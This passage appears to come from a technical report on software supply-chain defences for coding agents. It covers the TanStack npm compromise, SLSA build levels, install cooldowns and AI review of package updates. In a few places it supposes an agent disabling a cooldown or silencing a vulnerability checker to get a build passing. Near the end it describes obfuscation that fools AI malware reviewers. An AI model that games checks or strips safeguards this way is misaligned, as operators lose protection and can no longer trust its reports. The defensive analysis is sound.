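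OpenSSF also recommends that registries reject a release without provenance if the previous one had it, unless the maintainers have announced the change. npm evidently wasn't enforcing such a rule in February 2026, because it accepted the malicious Cline release. The rule would have stopped that release, but not the ones from TanStack.

### How the attacker got into the build

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. The attack started with a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone with a GitHub account can submit. One of TanStack's workflows measured how each proposal would affect package size, which required running the proposed code. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the workflow ran the code in a privileged mode that is safe for jobs such as labelling and commenting, but not for running a stranger's code. The workflow's author had tried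 to limit the danger with read-only permissions, but these didn't cover the build cache, which the release workflow also used. Cline had a similar weakness.

The attacker opened the pull request at about 10:49 UTC on May 11. The size check ran automatically, while another workflow waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. At 11:11 the attacker added malicious code, and by 11:29 a tampered cache had been saved under the name the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it, but the cache stayed.

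At 19:15 a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix, which started a release. The release workflow loaded the tampered cache and ran the attacker's code. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. But the malicious code took the build's identity token from memory and published directly to npm at 19:20:39, eight seconds before the build ended in failure. A second merge had already started another release, and the malicious code published from it in the same way at 19:26:14. The attacker had now published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages without stealing a password or changing the release workflow or the main branch.

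The attacker had also attributed the malicious commit to a made-up author called "claude". Anyone can put any name on a commit, which is another reason to treat the Claude co-author line in the PromptMink case as weak evidence of Claude's involvement.

An outside researcher reported the malware on TanStack's public issue tracker at about 19:50. TanStack's summary says this took less than 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the report nearly half an hour after the first releases. TanStack asked npm to remove the files at about 20:30 and began marking the versions as deprecated at about 21:00. It couldn't delete most of them itself, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that other packages depend on.

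The malware ran during installation and stole credentials for cloud accounts, GitHub and npm. It then tried to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. According to the SLSA project, the worm spread to other publishers' packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the incident was limited to the company's GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems. TanStack's postmortem does not establish how many people downloaded the malicious versions.

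### The dispute over Build Level 3

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to tamper with them. SLSA defines three levels above zero, and each includes the requirements of the one before:

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, but a forger can easily get around it |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
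| 3 | A service that also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, wrote on the day of the attack that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Level 3 records, and several other reports described them the same way. The SLSA project says the records were authentic but the build service didn't meet Level 3. One build had tampered with a cache that another build used, and the malicious code had reached the identity token used for signing, both of which a Level 3 service must prevent. The project rates npm's provenance at Level 2.

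The SLSA project is right that the TanStack releases did not reach Level 3, its highest build level. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, because otherwise Level 3 would have failed in public. But GitHub's *Artifact attestations* also places GitHub's build records at Level 2 by default, and says a project can reach Level 3 by running its builds in a separate, reusable workflow. Kurmi was still right about the more alarming part, that a worm was spreading through packages with valid records.

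A valid signature doesn't show which level a build meets, so whoever checks the record has to know how well the build service isolates its builds. A company that required Level 3 and applied the rule correctly would have rejected the malicious packages, along with every legitimate TanStack release built the same way. If it had treated any valid record as Level 3, it would have accepted them all.

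### Which repairs would have worked

The SLSA project discusses most of the repairs below. npm introduced the last one, staged publishing, shortly after the attack.

| Repair | Would it have caught the TanStack releases? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for the expected repository and workflow | No, both were correct | Any attack from inside the real build |
| Isolated builder | Yes, by keeping the tampered cache out of the release | Malicious source code or dependencies |
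| Records of source review | No, because TanStack's source was clean | Anything added during the build |
| Independent rebuilding | Yes, for users who waited for the result | Malicious source code or dependencies |
| Alert when a failed build publishes | Yes, but only after publication | Malware that lets the tests pass |
| Staged publishing | Probably, if a maintainer looked carefully | A hurried approval |

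An isolated builder would have stopped this attack before it reached the release. On GitHub, projects get isolation by handing the build to a shared workflow, so they have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Isolation also protects builds only from one another. If the malicious code had come from one of TanStack's listed dependencies, an isolated builder would have run it as a normal part of the build and signed an accurate record of the result.

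GitHub has since closed the route through the cache by stopping workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the main branch's cache (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, June 2026). This should also block the cache tampering that exposed Cline. The change doesn't bring every build up to Level 3, because a project's trusted builds can still share a cache.

A week earlier, GitHub (2026) had changed the standard tool for fetching code into a build. The new version blocks the most common ways of loading an outsider's pull request into a privileged workflow. Workflows that follow a major version of the tool were due to get the change automatically on July 16, but maintainers have to upgrade those pinned to an exact version themselves. TanStack's vulnerable workflow used version 6.0.2, so it would not have received the change automatically.

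TanStack restructured the size check and deleted its caches on the evening of the attack. It later considered restricting who may submit pull requests, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

**Records of source review.** SLSA's newer source levels record how each change got into a repository, including whether the project's review rules were in force. These records would have been genuine for the TanStack releases, because the maintainers had merged the harmless fixes. The source linked from the build record contained no malicious code. Source records would help more in a case like Amazon Q, where the attacker put malicious code into the repository, if the review rules required a second person's approval and the stolen token couldn't bypass them.

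A source check might still have caught one part of the TanStack attack. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains that the malicious versions listed an extra dependency at an address that appeared to be inside TanStack's own repository. The address led to a commit in the attacker's copy of the repository, because GitHub also serves commits from copies under the original project's address. Nobody at TanStack had reviewed that commit, so a rule requiring review records for dependencies too would have rejected it. But SLSA rates a package separately from its dependencies, so users would have to apply the rule to each dependency themselves.

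A simpler defence against that extra dependency is to refuse dependencies from git addresses. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), version 12 of npm's command-line program was to do this by default. That would probably have stopped these particular packages from starting their malware, but an attacker could instead hide the malware in the library's normal code.

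**Independent rebuilding** means that somebody else builds the package from the same source on separate machines. A clean rebuild of TanStack would have had neither the extra dependency nor the 2.3-megabyte malware file. The difference would have been obvious even if the two builds didn't normally match byte for byte. Users who took their packages from the rebuilder would have avoided the malware.

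Rebuilding takes time, and the attacker's packages were available as soon as npm accepted them. A rebuild therefore helps only if the installation waits until it has been compared with the published package, or uses the rebuilt copy instead. Somebody also has to pay for rebuilding every release. And a rebuild reproduces any malicious code already in the source or in a listed dependency, so it wouldn't have helped with Amazon Q.

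Both malicious releases came from builds that failed within seconds, which should be easy to detect automatically. An alert when the first build failed would have given TanStack about five and a half minutes to cancel the second build and prevent half of the malicious versions.

The SLSA project estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. This seems too optimistic for an alert alone, because TanStack learned of the attack within about half an hour anyway. Much of the remaining delay came from investigating and waiting for npm to remove the files. The alert would save hours only if the registry responded to it automatically, for example by quarantining the release. The alert also depends on the attacker being careless, since TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, and a better-written version could have left the build looking successful.

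**Staged publishing.** TanStack objected in its postmortem that once a project sets up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can publish without a person reviewing the release. npm made staged publishing generally available 11 days after the attack. Uploads can now go into a queue, where a maintainer has to approve them with two-factor authentication before anyone can install them. GitHub, which runs npm, recommends limiting trusted publishing to this queue. With that limit, the stolen identity token could have queued the 84 malicious versions but not released them.

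A maintainer would still have had to notice that something was wrong. Two sets of releases for 42 packages within six minutes, both from failed builds, should have looked suspicious. But the maintainers had just merged two fixes and may have expected a release, so one in a hurry could have approved the first set. Since September, npm has kept the approval button disabled until its malware scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

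The same update lets a project set up several trusted workflows for one package, each with its own permissions. npm accepts a release if any one of them allows it. An attacker could therefore use a forgotten workflow that permits direct publishing to bypass the queue, much as Cline's leftover token provided a way around its automated workflow.

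## Waiting before installing

Besides staged publishing at the registry, an installation can impose its own delay by rejecting any release younger than a minimum age. Developers call this a cooldown. It relies on somebody else finding a malicious release and getting it removed before the wait is over. It also delays security fixes, because they arrive as new releases too.

### How cooldowns work

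A package manager with a cooldown looks up each version's publication time in the registry, ignores versions that are too recent, and installs the newest of the rest. In *Package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) counts five JavaScript package managers that added the feature within six months.

Defaults still differ between package managers. According to npm, its `min-release-age` setting is off by default. pnpm, a popular alternative to npm, made a one-day wait the default in version 11, and Yarn did the same for new projects in version 4.15 (Yarn, 2026). Update bots apply the wait earlier, before they propose an update. Since July, GitHub's Dependabot, which opens pull requests for dependency updates, has waited three days before proposing new releases (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The wait applies even to projects that have never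 configured one (GitHub, *Dependabot options reference*).

| Tool | Wait by default | How an urgent fix gets through |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | None | If a wait is set, the user exempts the package |
| pnpm 11 | 1 day | The user exempts the package |
| Yarn 4.15 | 1 day, in new projects | The user exempts the package |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Security updates skip the wait |
| Renovate, another update bot | None, or 3 days for npm packages under its "best practices" settings | Security updates skip the wait |
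| VS Code extensions | 2 hours, for automatic updates | The user updates by hand |

The last row matters because many coding agents come as editor extensions. VS Code skips even the two-hour wait for publishers it trusts, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. An update published with a token stolen from one of them would presumably skip the wait too. For the agents' own programs, Claude Code's "stable" channel and OpenClaw's delayed updates provide a similar wait.

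### Exemptions and gaps

Dependabot immediately proposes security updates, which fix flaws with published advisories, and overrides the project's own cooldown in pnpm and Yarn for those updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package if the installed version has an advisory against it. npm has no such exemption. If `npm audit fix` finds a patched version that is too new, it keeps the vulnerable one, warns the user and exits with an error.

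The user can then exempt the package, but while the exemption is in force, npm will accept the package's newest release even if it is malicious. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has an experimental cooldown with a narrower exception, in which the developer names one exact version and the lockfile records the choice. This design seems better, partly because people forget to remove exemptions.

Automatic exemptions from the waiting period work only if someone has published an advisory. If a maintainer fixes a vulnerability without announcing it, the release looks ordinary and is delayed like any other.

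A bot's cooldown may not cover indirect dependencies. pnpm and npm apply their limits to the whole dependency tree, and in npm an exempt package's own dependencies still have to wait. But Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* explains that the bot checks only the updates it proposes and leaves indirect dependencies to the package manager. Renovate passes npm a cutoff date, but if the existing lockfile contains something newer, npm fails, and Renovate tries again without the cutoff and logs a warning. Renovate therefore recommends setting the cooldown in both Renovate and the package manager.

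A release can also be newer than it appears. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot goes by the date of the tagged commit, so a 100-day-old commit released today would pass a seven-day cooldown immediately. Old releases can also change, because PyPI has let maintainers add files long after publication. In July it announced plans to block additions more than 14 days after publication, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned Package Adoption* (2026).

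Some cooldowns fail without anyone noticing. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions an attack on the build tool Nx in which an old version of pnpm ignored its cooldown setting. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error if they find a setting they don't recognise.

A cooldown in a project's settings doesn't apply when an agent installs something outside that project, and an agent with permission to edit the settings can turn the cooldown off. A company can avoid both problems by putting the rule on a server between its machines and the public registries, provided that agents can't reach the registries any other way. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes such a server, which holds back npm and PyPI releases for seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases. This is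 to be expected even if the cooldown is useful, because malicious releases of popular packages are rare.

### A simple model

Suppose the registry removes a malicious release *w* hours after publication. An agent checks for updates every *T* hours, starting at a random time, and accepts only releases that are at least *D* hours old. It can install the malicious release only while the release's age is between *D* and *w*, so the chance that it does is

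min(1, max(0, *w* − *D*) / *T*)

For a release that stays up for eight hours, this gives:

| How often the agent checks | No delay | 6-hour delay | 1-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 33% | 8% | 0% |
| Every 4 hours | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Hourly | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Coding agents are often closer to the hourly row, because they install packages whenever a task requires them. A delay that is slightly too short gives such an agent almost no protection.

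The cost of waiting is that each known hole stays open for *D* more hours. Suppose the agent's dependencies have *m* malicious releases a year and *s* security fixes a year, and that attackers have a chance *q* per day of exploiting a hole while it is unfixed. If the delay is *d* days, the expected number of break-ins a year is roughly

*m* × (chance of installing the malicious release) + *s* × *q* × *d*

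The second term counts only the extra exposure from waiting. The next table uses invented numbers: one malicious release every 50 years (*m* = 0.02), ten fixes a year, hourly checks and an eight-hour exposure.

| Delay | *q* = 0.01% a day | *q* = 0.1% a day | *q* = 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 day | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 3 days | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.300 |
| 7 days | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.700 |

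If attackers rarely exploit known holes in these packages, even a week's delay is better than none. At an exploitation rate of 0.1% a day, a one-day delay is better than none, but a three-day delay is worse. At 1% a day, all of these delays do more harm than good. Checking less often also weakens the case for a delay. With daily checks, the top row falls to 0.007, and at 0.1% a day, no delay is better than a one-day delay.

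In this model, the best delay is either zero or just long enough to outlast the malicious release. Waiting is safer if *m* divided by the larger of *T* and *w* exceeds *s* times the hourly chance of exploitation. Real exposures vary in length, so a sensible delay has to cover most of them, and each further day adds less protection but the same risk of exploitation.

An exemption that covers most security fixes matters more than the choice between a one-day and a three-day wait. If nine of the ten fixes skip the wait, a three-day delay at 0.1% a day causes 0.003 break-ins a year instead of 0.030.

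The model also depends on the registry removing the malicious release, because a newer version has to wait out the cooldown too. When Cline released 2.4.0, it deprecated the malicious 2.3.0 but left it available. With a one-day cooldown, 2.3.0 would have become old enough to install eight hours before 2.4.0 did, and a package manager that ignored the deprecation would have chosen it during those eight hours.

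The same problem arises with releases that are faulty but not malicious, which maintainers usually replace without removing. Renovate's documentation gives an example where version 1.1.1 comes out an hour after 1.1.0. Renovate proposes 1.1.0 first, because it is the only one old enough. Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping a version if another follows shortly afterwards, because the second probably fixes something. It would be sensible for other tools to add this rule too.

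### How quickly people catch malicious releases

William Woodruff, whose November 2025 post popularised cooldowns, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week, according to Nesbitt. A seven-day cooldown would therefore have stopped most of them.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. Registries removed malicious versions of axios, Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit within hours, and GitHub says a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages that together had 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours.

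These counts support some delay, but they don't show that three days is better than one, or seven better than three. They also include only discovered attacks. A backdoor that nobody has found yet has no known exposure time, so the true share of short exposures is lower than the counts suggest.

The attacks on agents fit the same pattern in channels that scanners monitored. A one-hour delay would have been enough to avoid both malicious `agent-framework` releases. Even if agents had a cooldown for skills, a week's wait wouldn't have helped against the Paperclip skills, which stayed malicious for about three weeks.

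### What open-source projects chose

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined which projects turned on Dependabot's cooldown while it was still optional. From the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, the study selected the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration, then tracked every change to those configurations from July 2025 to April 2026.

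Only 135 repositories (9%) adopted a cooldown. Two of the researchers read the related commits, pull requests and issues to work out why these projects had adopted one. They found a motive in 92 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 cases the project was responding to a warning from a linter, a program that checks configuration files for mistakes.

Most projects used simple cooldown settings. The researchers counted each package ecosystem within a repository separately, since a project might use both npm and PyPI. Of the 251 that had a cooldown at the end of the study, 244 had a general delay, and 157 of those used seven days. Fewer than 10% had separate delays for major, minor or patch releases. Six later lengthened their general delay from three or four days to seven, and none shortened it.

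Much of the agreement on a week probably comes from zizmor, the linter that prompted many of the changes, which by default flags any delay under seven days. The 157 choices therefore can't be treated as independent judgements that a week is best. Tanaka and colleagues say that their study doesn't establish a best delay, and they didn't measure whether the adopters avoided any attacks.

No repository permanently removed its cooldowns. Homebrew's maintainers temporarily removed theirs while investigating why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests. Another repository had no delay because its Dependabot configuration contained `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`. Under GitHub's current default, the delay would be three days.

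### Agents that choose old versions

Coding agents also delay updates by accident when they recall old version numbers. The YUL study by Sharma and colleagues (November 2026) shows where this happens most and how well YUL, which requires the latest release, corrects it.

The researchers built 60 tasks around the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems. Each task described a feature to build, such as a Python script for heavy matrix calculations, without mentioning a package. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did every task three times with YUL and three times without it. The researchers left out runs in which the agent didn't declare the expected package.

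| Without YUL | Opus 5.5: outdated version | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: outdated version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 runs | 30 of 30 runs |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm and PyPI together | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The differences come mostly from whether the agent looked anything up. Commands such as `npm install` fetch the newest version automatically. GitHub Actions has no equivalent, so both agents wrote version labels from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when version 7.0.1 was out. This mistake has the disadvantages of both policies. The agent misses three major versions, and it can still receive a malicious release as soon as someone moves the `v4` label to one.

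With YUL on, the agents ended up with the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs (93%) and 52 of 54 outdated DeepSeek runs (96%). In both failed DeepSeek runs, the model distrusted YUL's message. Opus never expressed distrust, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to Claude Code. It labels the message as coming from a hook (a user-installed check) and tells the model to treat hooks as the user's own feedback. OpenCode presented the same text as a tool error.

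The study measured whether a version was the latest, not whether it was safe. A version one day behind counts as outdated even if the newer release only corrects a spelling mistake.

YUL's rule can also conflict with a cooldown. If an agent pins the exact version that YUL requires and it is only two hours old, npm with a one-day cooldown will not install it. A version range that includes the latest release would satisfy both, because npm could install an older version within the range. A simpler fix would be for YUL to require the newest release that has passed the cooldown, unless that release has a known vulnerability.

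*Dependency cooldown considered harmful* describes a similar deadlock in automated builds. A maintainer publishes a security fix, the vulnerability checker fails the build because the fix is missing, and the cooldown hides the fix from the package manager. A person would look up the advisory and make an exception, but an agent told to get the build passing might remove the cooldown altogether or silence the checker.

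### Arguments against waiting

If everyone waits a week before installing an update, malware might go unnoticed for that week. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, who have to get hacked before anyone raises the alarm.

Woodruff replied in carlana's forum thread on the essay that users who wait mostly free-ride on security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly and don't need victims to find it. Scanners found the recent compromises of Trivy and LiteLLM, for example. The incidents involving agents support this reply, because StepSecurity and SafeDep flagged the malicious Cline and `agent-framework` releases within minutes. Both companies scan releases without waiting for them to age, so they would have found the malware just as fast if every user had been waiting.

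But the essay is still right that some people are harmed unnecessarily, because people without a cooldown install the malware during those hours and this doesn't help scanners detect it sooner. The essay proposes an upload queue instead. Registries would hold every release for a few days while scanners examine it, and would notify the project's maintainers. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue would protect everyone, including an agent that installs something outside its project, and would make stolen publishing credentials less useful. Woodruff agrees that a queue is the more correct design but thinks it is harder to get adopted, because registries would have to decide which urgent fixes may skip it.

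A patient attacker can outlast any cooldown. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils followed a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust. GitHub is a little too pessimistic about builds, since an outsider spotted the TanStack releases, which came from a compromised build, within about half an hour. A cooldown's effectiveness depends on how well the attacker hides the code. Attackers have to keep it hidden for days, which is much harder than publishing a credential stealer and collecting what they can before it is detected. Cooldowns help least with channels that nobody scans carefully, such as the skill directories.

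The third worry is that AI helps attackers turn a published fix into a working attack faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that every hour's delay gives attackers another hour to exploit the hole, and recommends watching security advisories closely. Sharma and colleagues cite David Wheeler's argument that software now needs faster updates because of the number of new vulnerabilities. In the model above, a one-day delay carries half the risk of not waiting when *q* is 0.1% a day, but five times the risk when *q* is 1% a day.

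GitHub's case for three days is based on how quickly people catch malware. It gives no estimate of *q* and leaves out how quickly attackers exploit patched flaws. The argument from AI is therefore hard to quantify, but it is a strong reason to let security fixes through immediately and keep the delay for everything else short. It is a weaker reason to abandon cooldowns, because AI also helps attackers publish malware quickly. Seth Larson, who asked Nesbitt to survey the tools, wants cooldowns so that responses to automated attacks come "back into the realm of human intervention".

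For many projects, a cooldown is also a small part of the total delay. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report from February 2026 in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. A project that far behind would be far safer if it installed each update as soon as a three-day cooldown ended.

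## Reviewing a change before it is applied

Waiting to install an update achieves little if the tool or skill is obscure and nobody else examines it. The operator then has to review the update or install it unread.

### What a reviewer compares

Suppose an agent uses a tool called `notes-search`, which finds text in a folder of the user's notes. According to the changelog, version 1.5 adds search by meaning as well as by exact words. A full review would compare six things with version 1.4:

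| What to compare | What version 1.5 changes | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 300 new lines for the new search | Do they do what the changelog describes? |
| Built package | One large file that merges the source with its libraries | Does a fresh build from the source produce the same file? |
| Dependencies | A new search library, listed with a version range | Who publishes it, and which version will the agent get? |
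| Install script | A new script that downloads a data file | Where does the file come from, and does the script check its hash? |
| Permissions | Network access, for the download | Does the tool need it after installation? |
| Instructions | A new description asks the model to include the recent conversation in each search | Why would a search need that? |

The new feature could plausibly need each change, but together the changes would let the tool read the user's notes and conversations and send them anywhere. Somebody therefore has to review the update as a whole.

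Suppose the reviewer builds the package from source and finds that the published file has an extra function that sends every search to an outside address. That function is reason enough to reject the update, but someone who had read only the public source would have approved it.

Bundling can make real comparisons harder to read. JavaScript developers often use it to merge a project's own code and its libraries into one or a few files. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bundle can be several megabytes, with the project's own code making up only a small part. A different version of the bundling program could change much of the file without changing what the code does.

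The new library's version range is a problem even if its current version is harmless. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that SafeDep's researchers demonstrated in January 2026, using a script with an unpinned dependency. At the time of review, the dependency is harmless or doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing malicious for a reviewer to find. The attacker publishes a malicious version later, and the script fetches it the next time it runs. Pinning the dependency prevents the attack and takes almost no effort.

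Software could do some of these comparisons. Bhardwaj proposes recording which capabilities each version of a skill requires. The record would show, for example, that an update needs network access when the previous version didn't. MCP tools don't declare the access they need, so a reviewer has to work it out from the code.

### What people can review

*Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm* (Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of about 2,000 updates. A plain comparison of the old and new versions averaged 326 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 lines of 40 characters. Removing comments, standardising variable names and dropping repeated code reduced the average to 88 kilobytes, which would still take a person hours to read carefully. A few huge files probably inflate these averages, and many updates need no code review, since 71.7% of 29,880 updates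 to popular packages over nearly three months changed no code or scripts. But an agent can have hundreds of dependencies, so reading even the remaining updates is unrealistic for most operators.

Reviewers can work much faster if software shows them where to look. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three specialists checked 7,787 package versions that other sources had listed as malicious. They judged only the places that two scanners had flagged as suspicious. This took 287 hours of expert time, a little over two minutes per package, and they rejected 1,367 of the listings as mistakes. Reviewers who work this way are likely to miss anything the scanners overlook.

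Experts can also misjudge code that they do read. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports a mistake in its research dataset. For one package, the labels pointed to a remote-access command that was commented out and would never run, and omitted a live command that a language model found.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use, shows how a trusted maintainer can hide code from people who read the source. The attacker spent about two years building trust, according to Kan and colleagues, and released the backdoor in 2024. The release archive contained a build script that wasn't in the public repository, and this script extracted malicious code from files that looked like test data. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the script, but such archives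 normally contain extra generated files, so the difference might not have looked suspicious. A developer discovered the backdoor while investigating why remote logins had become slow.

Confirmation prompts usually show much less than any of these reviewers saw. Kan and colleagues point out that approving a tool call doesn't verify the code behind it. If an agent asks for permission to search the notes for "budget", the prompt looks the same before and after the malicious update. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) notes that package managers may report known vulnerabilities but don't help developers judge whether the resulting set of dependencies is authentic.

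A better prompt would describe the differences that matter, for example that version 1.5 requests network access, runs a new script during installation and contains code that is not in its public source. Most users could then make a sensible decision without reading any code.

### How well language models review updates

Most evaluations of AI reviewers use whole packages, but Wyss and colleagues tested updates. They gave three models the reduced comparison of each update and asked whether it was malicious. The harmless updates came from the 1,000 npm packages that other packages depend on most and from 1,000 chosen at random. The malicious samples were 46 real updates and 163 copies of well-known packages with malware added.

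All three models caught all 209 malicious samples. GPT-4o raised 8 false alarms on the 2,000 harmless updates, GPT-4 Turbo raised 16 and Gemini 2.0 Flash raised 75.

The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The 163 copies appear to come from one campaign and contain similar cryptocurrency miners, so the 46 real updates matter most. Even if those 46 were independent samples, catching all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The attacks were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

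Wyss and colleagues then ran GPT-4o on 7,661 new updates to popular packages from October 2024 to January 2025. The model flagged seven, and the researchers could not confirm that any of them were malicious. Seven alarms is a manageable number, but the trial doesn't show that the model would have caught a real attack.

In the trial, the system also skipped updates that changed no code or scripts, on the assumption that the researchers would separately check any popular dependency. But a newly created dependency has few downloads, so if an attacker's update only added one, the system could skip both the update and the dependency.

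A model reviewing an update has less to read than one reviewing a whole package, but it also sees less context, which can make harmless changes look suspicious. For example, all three models flagged an update that replaced a package's code with a notice that the package was no longer maintained. Malicious updates may also be better hidden than the malware in whole-package tests. The malicious packages that Ryan and colleagues used had a median length of 36 lines, whereas an attacker who hijacks an update can hide code in a large, legitimate project.

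*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2025) has the best whole-package results. In its system, one model plans the investigation and assigns tasks to two others, which decode hidden code and look up web addresses. Toda and Mori tested the system on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless PyPI packages. On the first attempt it caught 492 malicious packages and timed out on the other eight, which it caught on later attempts. It raised two false alarms among the 2,475 harmless packages it finished, a rate of 0.08%. In both cases the code was insecure but not malicious.

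CHASE reads only the installation file, the package's main startup file and the Python files that the startup file imports. Toda and Mori cite an earlier study in which 87.6% of malicious packages ran their payload at installation or import. An attacker who knew about the limit could put the malware in a file that CHASE doesn't read. CHASE might have missed the malicious `agent-framework` releases, for example, because their malware ran whenever Python started.

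Ryan and colleagues found many more false alarms. They tested 13 models with five prompting methods and up to three randomness settings. Detection was usually good, but in 51% of these configurations, more than half of the flagged packages were harmless. They ran this test on only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages from their collection of 4,070. Twelve of the models were open-weight, and several were small. GPT-4.1, the only proprietary model, did almost perfectly. The results are therefore a good reason to test a particular setup before relying on it, but weak evidence that language models in general raise too many false alarms.

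The setup of a review system can matter as much as the model it uses. Guo and colleagues compared two systems that both used GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard, which shows the model similar examples of known malware, caught 93.8% of malicious packages. SocketAI, which they rebuilt from its published description, caught 44.4%. SocketAI instructs the model to challenge its own reports of suspicious code and reads at most 20 files per package.

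| Reviewer | What it judged | Malicious samples caught | Harmless samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Wyss and colleagues) | npm updates | 209 of 209 | 8 of 2,000 (0.4%) |
| CHASE (Toda and Mori) | PyPI packages | 492 of 500 at the first attempt | 2 of 2,475 (0.08%) |
| IntelGuard (Guo and colleagues) | npm packages | 93.8% of 6,420 | 108 of 7,288 (1.5%) |

All of these models are old, and newer ones would probably do better on the same samples. But attackers can use newer models too, and these samples are mostly ordinary malware. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 80.3% of malicious packages used no evasion technique.

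### When most alarms are false

In the CHASE test, one package in six was malicious, and 492 of the 494 first-attempt alarms were correct. Malicious updates to established packages are much rarer, so most alarms would be false at the same error rates.

Suppose a fraction *p* of updates is malicious, and a reviewer catches a fraction *d* of these and flags a fraction *f* of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are genuine is

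*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If one update in 10,000 is malicious, CHASE's rates give

0.0001 × 0.984 / (0.0001 × 0.984 + 0.9999 × 0.0008) ≈ 0.11

About eight in nine alarms would be false. Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate of 674,300 npm updates a month. At that volume, with about 67 malicious updates a month, the results would be:

| Error rates from | Genuine alarms a month | False alarms a month | Share genuine | Share genuine if 1 in 1,000 updates is malicious |
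|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | 66 | 540 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 2,700 | 2.4% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 25,300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The frequency of malicious updates is an assumption, and CHASE's false-alarm rate was measured on whole Python packages. The test produced only two false alarms, so the true rate could be several times higher.

PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own detector did much better, averaging 2.48 genuine alarms and 2.18 false ones a day when run on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. This was possible partly because malware is more common among all PyPI uploads, which include packages that attackers create from scratch, than among updates to existing packages. The detector found about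 one malicious package per 1,000.

A single operator can tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate than a registry can. With 5,000 updates a year and GPT-4o's rates, an operator would get 20 false alarms a year, which is not much work. Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to accept a 10% false-alarm rate for a company that used 1,596 packages, and it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. The more serious problem is that the operator might dismiss a real attack out of habit. If one update in 10,000 is malicious, 20 false alarms a year would amount to about 40 for every real attack.

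### Attacks on the reviewer

An AI reviewer reads material that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can design it to get past the review. In Kan and colleagues' tests, obfuscation cut a scanner's rejection rate from 98.3% to 6.7%. Wyss and colleagues tried milder tricks, such as assembling the address `pastebin.com` from fragments of one or two letters, but fooled GPT-4o only when they also spread the malicious code across a large update.

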